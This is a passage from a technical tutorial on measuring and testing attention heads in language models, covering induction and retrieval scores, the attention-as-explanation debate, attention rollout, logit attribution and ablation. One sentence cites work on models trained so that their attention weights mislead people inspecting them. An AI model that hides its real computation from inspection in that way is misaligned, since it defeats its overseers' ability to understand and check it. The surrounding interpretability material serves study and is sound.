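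Mean attention distance depends on length too. A head that spreads its weight evenly has a mean distance of 4.5 tokens at the 10th token and 499.5 at the 1,000th. The mean can also be a distance at which the head never attends. If half the weight is one token back and half is 99 tokens back, the mean is 50. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) avoids this by measuring the share of attention within the previous five positions.

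### The induction score by hand

Take the sequence "cup rain six cup rain six", so n = 3, and suppose a head has this invented pattern:

| | 1 cup | 2 rain | 3 six | 4 cup | 5 rain | 6 six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cup | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 rain | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 six | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 cup | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 rain | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
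| 6 six | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Only rows 4 to 6 count, because nothing has repeated before then. Row 4 is the second "cup". The first "cup" is at position 1 and "rain" comes after it, so the target is position 2 (4 − 3 + 1), where the weight is 0.70. The targets for rows 5 and 6 are positions 3 and 4, with weights of 0.60 and 0.50. The induction score is (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.60.

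The last target is in the second copy, because the token after the first "six" is the second "cup". *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) leaves this row out. Doing the same here would raise the score to 0.65. With that paper's 1,000-token blocks, one row makes no visible difference.

If the code uses i − n instead of i − n + 1, it reads the weights at positions 1, 2 and 3 (0.20, 0.05 and 0.05) and returns their mean, 0.10. This is the duplicate-token score, which measures attention to the earlier copy of the same token. The error gives a strong induction head a low score and would make a head that only finds duplicates look like an induction head.

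A first version of *induction heads* made this mistake and supposedly recovered all five known induction heads of GPT-2 small. The tests passed because they checked for the same wrong target. The error became apparent only when an example was written out in words. With the correct index, the five heads scored between 0.81 and 0.93, and the next head scored 0.55.

Published definitions don't settle the index either. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines the prefix-matching score, the usual name for the induction score, as attention from the second [A] back to the first [A], which is the duplicate-token index. *Some common confusion about induction heads* words it the same way. Olsson and colleagues' appendix describes attention to "the tokens that preceded the same token in earlier repeats", which, taken literally, is i − n − 1, but their main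 definition makes clear that they mean the token that induction predicts next.

This code computes the three stripe scores for the GPT-2 model from section 2, with a BOS token in front of the blocks:

```python
n = 50
ids = torch.stack([torch.randperm(40000)[:n] + 1000 for _ in range(20)])
bos = torch.full((20, 1), tok.bos_token_id)
x = torch.cat([bos, ids, ids], dim=1)

i = torch.arange(n + 1, 2 * n)
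assert torch.equal(x[:, i - n + 1], x[:, i + 1])

def stripe(A, back, first):
    i = torch.arange(first, A.shape[-1])
    return A[..., i, i - back].mean(dim=(0, -1))    # one score per head

with torch.no_grad():
    patterns = model(x, output_attentions=True).attentions
for A in patterns:
    previous  = stripe(A, 1, 1)
    duplicate = stripe(A, n, n + 1)
    induction = stripe(A, n - 1, n + 1)
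```

The assertion catches a wrong index by checking that the token at an induction target is the same as the token that comes next in the text, so it doesn't depend on how anyone describes the target. `randperm` prevents a token from occurring twice within a block, because a repeated token would give an induction head two valid targets.

### Choices that change a score

Suppose you are using two prompts to test whether a head is a previous-token head, with a threshold of 0.5. The short prompt has 10 rows to score, each with a weight of 0.8 on the previous token. The long prompt has 90 rows. The weight on the previous token is 0.7 in 30 of them and 0.1 in the other 60, where most of the weight is on the first token.

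| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average each prompt, then average the prompts | 0.55 | Passes |
| Average all rows together | 0.35 | Fails |
| Take the highest weight in any row | 0.80 | Passes |
| Count the rows where the previous token gets the most weight | 0.40 | Fails |

Averaging by prompt gives each of the 10 short rows nine times the influence of a long one. This is reasonable if prompts are the units you want to generalise over, and it prevents one long document from dominating. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) averages this way over 100 random sequences of 100 to 892 tokens. Taking the maximum helps find candidate heads, but a head can pass because of a chance high score on a single row.

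Counting the rows in which the expected token gets the largest weight ignores how large that weight is. A head with 0.45 on the previous token and 0.05 on each of eleven others would get a perfect count but fail a test that requires an average weight of 0.5. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) uses a count, and calls a head positional if its largest weight goes to the same relative position at least 90% of the time. Earlier work had called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) checked that head on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention in 42% of cases, which makes the label doubtful by the 90% standard.

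A head's score also depends on which rows are included in the denominator. The TransformerLens function `detect_head` compares each pattern with a template. According to the code in *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026), its default score divides the weight in the expected places by the total weight in the whole pattern. On a block repeated once, half the rows have no induction target, so a perfect induction head scores only about 0.5. Head 5.1 would drop from 0.86 to about 0.43, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject nearly every head.

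If you pass the same code a list of prompts with a named template, it scores each prompt with the default settings and ignores the options you chose, including the one that leaves out attention to the BOS token. Calling the function once per prompt avoids this. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module* recommends the default scoring method for exploration and an alternative, based on absolute differences, for precise work. Unlike the default, the alternative can distinguish a predicted split of 0.2 and 0.8 between two tokens from an even split.

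If a block occurs more than twice, a token can have several earlier copies, so an induction head can have several valid targets. *Rethinking the Role of Scale* uses four copies of each block and adds up the attention weight on all targets in each row, so a perfect head scores 1. Averaging the individual entries would give the same head 0.5, because the second, third and fourth copies of a token have 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 targets in total but a combined weight of only 3.

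#### From tokens to words

Some questions are about words, such as whether a head attends from a verb to its subject. Tokenizers split many words, so you have to merge tokens first. One way is to add up the columns of a word's tokens and average their rows, which keeps every row summing to one.

Merging tokens into words can change the score considerably. Suppose the tokens are "model", "interpret" and "ability". At "interpret", a head puts 0.6 of its attention on "model" and 0.4 on "interpret" itself. At "ability", it puts 0.1 on "model", 0.8 on "interpret" and 0.1 on "ability". The previous-token score over these two rows is 0.7. After merging, the weight from "interpretability" to "model" is (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35, and the remaining 0.65 is attention from the word to itself.

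Scores calculated with and without merging the tokens of split words are both valid, but they measure different things. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) finds that attention in layer 1 reads from the preceding position both inside split words and between whole words. The experiment copied the output of this attention from one run into another and measured how far the later representation moved towards that of the first run. It closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for pairs of ordinary words. Merging the tokens before scoring therefore hides the case where this attention has the larger effect.

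#### Where to put the threshold

A fixed threshold is easier to pass by chance in a short prompt than in a long one. Even weights over four tokens give each one 0.25. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) simulated random attention to set thresholds for above-chance attention at the 1% level. The thresholds were 0.72 for contexts of 4 tokens, 0.35 for 8 and 0.16 for 16. In a 2,000-token prompt, an average of 0.1 on one predicted token is far above what even weights would give.

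A head can score well above chance without being a clear example of the behaviour. In GPT-2 small, choosing a threshold is easy because any value between 0.55 and 0.81 gives the same five heads. Olsson and colleagues found that scores separate less sharply in larger models, so the number of "induction heads" in those models depends more on the threshold. Many studies instead take the ten or twenty highest-scoring heads, which produces a list even when no head in the model shows the behaviour. Publishing all the scores lets readers apply a different threshold.

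Even a score near 1 shows only that a head meets half of the definition in section 1, because an induction head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues measured this with a copying score. They converted a head's output into changes to the logits, subtracted the mean and kept only the increases. The score is the attended token's share of those increases, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores.

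*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that, of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in an ordinary model, two lowered the logit of the correct token. In a variant trained without credit for tokens that induction could predict, six of the top ten did. Someone classifying heads by attention pattern alone would have given all ten heads in each model the same label.

### Retrieval heads

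An induction head finds its target by matching a token that has occurred before. But when a model answers a question about a long document, it may need to copy a passage that the question doesn't repeat word for word. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a needle-in-a-haystack test to look for heads that do this. They placed a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers.

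A head counts as copying a token if, as the model writes its answer, the head's largest weight goes to a token in the needle and the model generates that same token. The retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that the head copies. If the needle has ten tokens and a head copies nine, the head's score is 0.9. The test needs only one row of the pattern per generated token, so storage is not a problem even for long prompts.

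Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and 10 needle positions. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. Only 3 to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45 to 73% scored zero. The threshold is a choice, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats it as an adjustable setting.

A head that copies one in ten of the needle's tokens in every test has an average score of 0.1, and so does a head that copies the whole needle in a tenth of the tests and nothing in the rest. To distinguish such heads, Wu and colleagues also report activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. It is 1 for the first head and 0.1 for the second. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads were active in every test, while weaker heads were active only for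 certain parts of a needle or certain texts.

The rule also ignores every weight except the largest. If a head puts 0.35 on the first token and 0.30 on the right needle token, it gets no credit. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, replaced the count with a sum:

QRscore = (1 / number of question tokens) × Σ A[q, d]

Here q runs over the tokens of the question and d over the tokens of the passages that contain the answer. If a question has two tokens, and a head puts 0.3 of its attention weight on these passages at the first token and 0.5 at the second, the score is 0.4. The model doesn't have to generate anything, and a head can score highly for attending to a relevant passage even if the answer paraphrases it.

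Zhang and colleagues scored heads on 70 realistic questions about long conversations. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of their top 32 heads were also among the top 32 by the copying rule. Removing their heads hurt performance on the needle test more than removing the heads chosen by the copying rule, even though those had been chosen on that kind of test. Zhang and colleagues changed both the formula and the data, so the small overlap doesn't show how much each change contributed to the difference.

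#### Do retrieval heads change from token to token?

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying rule at each generated token instead of averaging. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were active at a typical step, and 238 of the 1,024 heads were active at least once. The Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged 0.35 between the active heads and a fixed list of the top 20, and 0.28 between the active heads at neighbouring steps. They concluded that a fixed list misses most of what happens.

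The numbers support a weaker conclusion, that the heads that copy change from one token to the next but, in this model, mostly come from a pool of about a tenth of all heads. With 13 active heads and a list of twenty, the similarity can be at most 13/20, or 0.65. A value of 0.35 corresponds to eight or nine shared heads, about two thirds of the active ones. When Lin and colleagues extended the list to 100 heads, the similarity fell to 0.12. The maximum for a list of that length is 0.13, so nearly all the active heads must have been on it, although Lin and colleagues took the fall as evidence that even a long list leaves most of them out. The share of active heads that are on the list would be a clearer measure.

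### Random tokens and ordinary text

Random sequences remove the usual statistics of language (see section 1), and *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives this as one reason for using them. A high score on these sequences shows that a head can do induction, but not how much of what it does on ordinary text is induction.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, computed the induction score of heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on a standard text dataset. They averaged the attention weight wherever a token had occurred before and the same token followed it again. The score helped find heads that copy literally, many of them in early layers. It misses what they call fuzzy induction, in which a head matches something other than the exact token. One such head handles rhyme. At "gleam" in a poem, it attends to the line break after "dream",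 which helps predict the end of the line. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". Random sequences would not reveal this behaviour either, because they contain no rhymes or translations to match.

The kind of random token matters too. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) studies SpiritLM, a model whose vocabulary includes both text and speech tokens. It computes three prefix-matching scores for each head, using random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture of the two. A score from text tokens alone would not show whether the head does the same for speech.

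The number of repetitions can change a score as well. *Not induction heads created equal* (Saanum, 2025) tested heads on sequences in which the same token has different successors in different contexts. Most of the induction heads preferred the successor from the matching context. One head spread its attention evenly over all contexts for the first three repetitions and only then focused on the matching one, so a test that repeats a block only once would miss this change.

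The previous-token score has no single standard input. Olsson and colleagues computed it on a text from the training data, while *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used random tokens and found that heads 2.2 and 4.11 scored highest in GPT-2 small. Every score is worth computing on both kinds of input. A head that scores high on random tokens but low on text can produce the pattern but may rarely do so in practice. If it scores high on text but low on random tokens, it may be responding to grammar or common phrases.

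### Heads with several jobs

A score measures one behaviour, so a head with a high score may also do other things. Luger and colleagues examined a head that earlier work had linked to keeping track of line width. At a line break, it attends to the previous line break. It also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the tokenizer splits in two, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The queries, keys and outputs for these behaviours fell into separate clusters, so the head seems to do three unrelated things. The last two would both count towards a previous-token score, because in each the head attends to the token immediately before.

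Most heads may do more than one task. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a tool that splits the output of attention into many features, and examined the ten features most tied to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. It estimates that over 90% of heads perform at least two tasks, but a table in the same appendix lists 81.9% as having several roles. The figure depends on how different two features must be to count as separate tasks. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a clearer case, a head that continues ordered sequences, such as from one number to the next, and also helps to complete acronyms.

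If you assign each head only the label with its highest score, you lose its other roles. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) instead ran a separate statistical test for each role in BERT. Depending on the task, between 42% and 89% of the heads that followed grammatical relations also qualified as local heads, which attend to nearby tokens. This is partly because grammatically related words are often adjacent, so the two labels can describe the same attention weights.

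*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) scores each head for two behaviours. Some heads attend to the next token to be copied, and others to the last token of the next word, which lets them copy a whole concept. A few heads in each model do both.

A head can also keep the same pattern from one prompt to another while the reason for it changes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced which earlier parts of a model cause a head to attend where it does, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". In GPT-2, heads received different information depending on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, small changes in wording had a similar effect. Across four languages, the models reused many of the same heads but often sent them language-specific information.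 Separate scores for each type of prompt would reveal a change in where a head attends, but finding a change in the cause requires this kind of tracing.

### Automatic labelling

The scores described so far find only behaviours that somebody has already thought of. Several recent projects ask a language model to suggest the label. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, showed Claude Sonnet 4 the largest 2.5% of each head's weights on short stories and asked for a Python program that predicts the pattern from the text. Claude revised each program once after seeing where it did well and badly. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150.

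Hayes and colleagues scored a program by intersection over union (IoU), which is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted weights at every entry, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If every row in both patterns sums to one and the patterns share a fraction m of their weight, the IoU is m / (2 − m). They then assigned each head the best program from the whole library. The mean IoU was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

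These scores overstate how well the programs explain the heads. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was one written for a different head. Many GPT-2 heads were best matched by programs that attend mainly to the first token. If a head puts 80% of its weight there, the program "always attend to the first token" gets an IoU of 0.8 / 1.2 = 67%, close to the GPT-2 average, but doesn't predict where the other 20% goes, which depends on the text. Leaving out the first token before scoring would be a harder test. Unlike a sentence describing a head, a program can be run on new text, and its output can even replace the head's pattern, as Hayes and colleagues also showed.

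Haklay and colleagues let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 choose its own experiments. It examined patterns, swapped activations between prompts and revised its hypotheses, averaging 14 tool calls per component. A second model compared its descriptions with those from six published studies. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a single request that included a fixed set of results. Claude also appeared to have memorised at least one of the studies, so a match with the literature is only weak evidence that a description came from the experiments. The published descriptions can be doubtful too, as with head 2.6 of Pythia-160M. Haklay and colleagues propose checking instead whether components with similar descriptions are interchangeable in the model.

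Franco and colleagues label the signals that reach a head instead of the head itself, so a head with several roles doesn't need a single description. A language model reads the contexts where a signal is strongest and describes what they have in common. A second model then uses the description to try to tell such contexts from random ones. The descriptions worked better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. Passing this test means only that a description carries some information about the signal.

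Heads can also be labelled without prompts. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) derives labels from a head's weights, and finds 38 heads in GPT-2 XL that map countries to their capitals. Such a label doesn't depend on the choice of text, but it only describes what the head would write if it attended to a country, not when the head attends to one. According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), researchers can also start from a neuron that predicts a particular token, find the heads that activate it, and have a model explain those heads.

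A label should predict the head's pattern on inputs that were not used to find it, whether a person or a program wrote the label. Luger and colleagues ran this test on the head that joins the two halves of a year. The examples suggested that the head works for all years from 1000 to 1999, since the tokenizer splits them all the same way. When they put each year into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

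## Testing whether a head's attention affects the output

A head score measures where a head attends, but a large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output. One reason is that the value vector it multiplies may be short, as in section 1's example. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and the other 0.1 on a token whose value vector has length 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second a vector of length 0.5, more than five times as long. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports real cases in which tokens with very little weight have very long value vectors.

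Even a large contribution may have no effect on the output if later layers don't use it. Other heads can also cancel what the head adds, as in the speech models of section 1, or take over its function when you remove it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention first became popular as an addition to recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest attention weights to explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). Most of their models used a recurrent network to read the text in both directions, a single attention layer to average the resulting vectors, and a final layer to make the prediction.

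Their first experiment compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the prediction and the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processed each word separately, the average rose to about 0.65 for both tasks.

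In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of a trained model and kept everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely affected the prediction. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, and often found them. In one negative review, the model had attended mainly to "waste". With the weight on "was" instead, the output was still 0.01, a clear negative. They argued that if two very different sets of weights fit the same prediction, neither shows which word was responsible. However, changing the weights did change the prediction for hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis.

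Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first experiment but objected to the second. Its search had found new weights for each text separately, and no trained model had produced them. A binary classifier also reduces a 179-word review to a single number, so many weightings can be expected to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests of their own.

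One test forced the model to weight all words equally. This hardly reduced performance on two news datasets, so those datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains the model's output. Another test trained eight models with different random seeds to measure how much attention varies when only the seed changes. Attention varied a lot on the records of patients without a diabetes diagnosis, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights look less remarkable.

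They also trained whole models to match the original's predictions while attending differently. This worked on all four remaining datasets, although the attention differed less than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. The last test gave fixed weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this network too. The table shows its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification:

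| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful in both cases, but on a dataset about anemia the alternative weights worked just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can be one explanation among several, and that its value depends on whether you need an explanation that is faithful to the computation or only plausible to a reader. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) makes the same objection to Jain and Wallace's artificial weights, but also describes models trained so that their real weights would mislead someone inspecting them.

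#### What applies to today's language models

Jain and Wallace suspected that attention explained little because the recurrent network had already mixed the words together. In a transformer, the inputs to every layer after the first are also mixed. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that put a weight of 0.87 on an unrelated "a" when reading "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a", so it would have been a mistake to read the pattern as a link between the words "Ivory" and "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

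It is also still true that different weights can produce the same result, as section 3 explained for long rows.

The finding that large changes in attention barely affect predictions is harder to apply to GPT-2. The model produces more than 50,000 logits instead of one number, so a change has more ways to show up. But it also has 144 heads, and when one is changed, the other 143 can still carry information. Jain and Wallace limited their conclusions mainly to recurrent networks.

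Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention weights should be tested as part of the model applies unchanged to transformer heads. Their equal-weights test also works for single heads. If replacing a head's pattern with equal weights over all the tokens it can read leaves the predictions unchanged, the head's choice of tokens didn't matter for those prompts. Their test with several seeds also raises the question of whether a head's importance is stable across training runs.

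### Weighting by the transformed value

The simplest improvement on raw weights is to include the vectors that they multiply. Section 1 did this with the length of the value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, went one step further and included the output projection, which can stretch or shrink a value. For a token with residual-stream vector x (after normalisation, in models that normalise first) and weight α, they calculate:

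1. The value vector, xW_V plus a bias if the model has one.
2. The transformed vector f(x), which is the value vector multiplied by W_O.
3. The length of αf(x).

In section 1's example, "the" has the value (4, 0), which W_O turns into (4, 0, 4), a vector of length 5.66. Multiplying that length by the attention weight on "the", 0.284, gives 1.61. "Cat" has about twice the weight, but its transformed vector has a length of 1.41, so the product is 0.81.

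Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that many heads put most of their weight on [SEP], a token that marks the end of a passage. For this token, the attention weight and the length of f(x) had a rank correlation of −0.69. Heads that put a large weight on [SEP] tended to give it a short vector, so it contributed little. The length of f(x) was also smaller for common words than for rare ones, while the weights showed almost no such trend.

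Length doesn't measure direction, though. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the prediction.

### Attention rollout

Both raw and value-weighted patterns describe a single layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace information back through all layers to the input tokens:

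1. Average the patterns of all heads in a layer to get one matrix W.
2. Replace it with A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix. This accounts for the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward.
3. Multiply the matrices of all layers, with later layers on the left.

Suppose a model has two layers and two input tokens, and the second token puts 0.6 of its weight on the first token in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2. Step 2 halves these weights to 0.3 and 0.1. The rollout from the second token to the first is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. The first term is the path through the first token's own vector, and the second is the path through information already copied in layer 1. The last layer's raw weight of 0.2 does not include that earlier copying.

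This calculation assumes that attention and the residual stream always contribute equally, that all heads matter equally, and that value vectors don't differ in length or direction. It also ignores the MLPs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of how attention could spread information, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

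Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer encoder that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They measured each token's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" token. In the last layer, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.71 with rollout and 0.29 with raw attention. For DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, they used gradients to measure importance instead, and the correlations were much weaker, at 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

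In models with a causal mask, rollout gives more weight to early tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If the second token attends equally to both tokens in each of 12 layers, its rollout weight on itself is 0.75¹², or about 3%, and the first token gets the other 97%. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) reports that rollout, when tried on generative models, had an average precision of 23.1% in finding the relevant part of a text. AtMan's own method, which changes the attention and measures the effect on the prediction, reached 73.7%.

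### A head's direct contribution to a logit

Because the logits are a sum of contributions (see section 1), you can calculate how much a head adds to the logit of one particular token. Ferrando and colleagues give the steps:

1. Take the head's output at the last position, after W_O.
2. Take the column of the unembedding matrix for the token of interest.
3. Compute their dot product.

To find out why a model prefers one answer to another, you subtract the second answer's column from the first answer's column in step 2. You can also apply the calculation to αf(x) for each attended token separately, and the results add up to the head's total contribution.

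Suppose the difference between the columns for two possible answers in section 1's example is (0, 1, −1). The three measures then give different pictures of the same row:

| Token | Weight | Length of αf(x) | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.284 | 1.61 | −1.14 |
| cat | 0.576 | 0.81 | +1.15 |
| sat | 0.140 | 0.20 | +0.14 |

"The" has the longest vector and works against the first answer. It nearly cancels the contribution of "cat", so the whole head adds only 0.16.

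For some heads, the attention weight is a good guide to the head's effect on the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* examines how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John in section 5. Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output, and their average attention weight on it is 0.59. The more a name mover attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to names but lower their logits, so the patterns alone would not distinguish the two kinds.

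In a real model, the final normalisation rescales the residual stream before the unembedding, so you have to apply the scale from the same forward pass to each head's output. The method also measures only each head's direct effect on the logits. A head in an early layer may have a direct effect near zero but still matter a great deal because later heads use its output.

### Ablation and activation patching

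Measuring a head's total effect requires changing the head and running the rest of the model again. In GPT-2, the mixed vectors of all heads are joined end to end before the output projection, so a hook at that point can replace one head's part:

```python
def replace_head(layer, head, new, d=64):
    part = slice(head * d, (head + 1) * d)
    def hook(module, args):
        z = args[0].clone()              # batch × tokens × (heads · d)
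        z[..., part] = new
        return (z,)
    proj = model.transformer.h[layer].attn.c_proj
    return proj.register_forward_pre_hook(hook)

handle = replace_head(9, 9, 0.0)         # zero ablation of head 9.9
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        ablated = model(**inputs).logits
finally:
    handle.remove()
```

The value of `new` determines the kind of ablation:

- **Zero ablation** uses 0.
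- **Mean ablation** uses the head's average output over a set of reference prompts.
- **Resample ablation** uses its output on one other prompt.

A fourth option is to take the output from a run with random noise added to the token embeddings. Like zero ablation, this can put the model in a state that never occurs normally.

The reference prompts determine what information the ablation removes. *Interpretability in the Wild* uses reference sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. The paper also averages each sentence template separately, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

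Activation patching means inserting activations from one run into another, and resample ablation is one form of it. You can patch in two directions. Inserting the head's output from an altered prompt into the normal run shows whether the model needs what the head normally supplies. Inserting the head's normal output into the run on the altered prompt shows whether that output is enough to restore the answer. The two tests can give opposite results. If either of two heads can do a job alone, removing one changes nothing, but restoring one brings back the whole effect. The reverse happens if the job needs both heads.

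Path patching limits the change to chosen routes. To find the name movers, *Interpretability in the Wild* replaced each head's output only on its way to the logits, through the residual stream and the MLPs, and left all other heads as they were. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the model's preference for the right name, while replacing 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, increased it.

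### Why ablation methods disagree

Suppose a head outputs a single number, and a later neuron subtracts 1 from it and replaces negative results with 0. On the prompt you are studying, the head outputs 4, so the neuron outputs 3. The head outputs 0 on half of the reference prompts and 4 on the other half.

| Ablation | Head's output | Neuron's output | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 3 |
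| Mean | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Resample, averaged over many draws | 0 or 4 | 0 or 3 | 1.5 |

The head never produces the mean value. If everything after the head were linear, mean ablation would give the same result as averaging over many resamples.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices matter for the circuit of 26 heads that *Interpretability in the Wild* identifies for the task with the two names. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit and calculates how much of the logit difference between the names remains, which was originally 87%. Resampling gave lower percentages than mean ablation, and ablating individual connections between components gave higher percentages than ablating whole components. With the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median percentage was well above 100%,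 so the circuit typically produced a larger logit difference in favour of the right name than the complete model did.

The result even depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 85%, while averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Miller and colleagues found percentages in the tens of thousands on individual prompts, so the spread is worth publishing as well as the average.

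They also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew exactly how it works. At each position, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the model, which makes the connection look essential. The connection looks useless under resampling, which replaces the information with identical information from another input, since positions don't change. Automatic methods based on resampling had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but only because the reference answer assumed zero ablation. They made no mistakes when compared with the reference answer for resampling.

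Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines what is being tested. For the sentences with two names, zero ablation includes the mechanism for predicting that a name should come next. With mean ablation, that prediction is already given, so the test covers only how the model picks the right name.

### Backup heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* describes backup heads, which normally contribute little to the answer but start copying the right name when you remove the name movers. Ablating a name mover therefore underestimates its normal contribution. Suppose a name mover adds 2 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 1.6 once the name mover is removed. The logit difference then falls by only 0.4, which could make the name mover seem unimportant.

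A small effect from ablating one head shows only that the rest of the model can produce nearly the same output without it. Comparing this effect with the head's direct contribution in a run without ablation reveals whether other heads are compensating. Path patching prevents this compensation by keeping the other heads' outputs fixed. You can also ablate suspected backup heads together with the main heads and check whether the combined effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects.

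Compensation seems to occur in larger models too. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to alter between 3% and 10% of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku to stop it from repeating a name. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that, without freezing, later heads start attending to the name when earlier ones stop, but they have not studied this in detail.

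### Why a head attends where it does

The methods so far measure only the effects of an attention pattern. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic also wanted to know what causes a head to attend to a particular token. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split the residual stream into a sum of many features, most of which are inactive at any one time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

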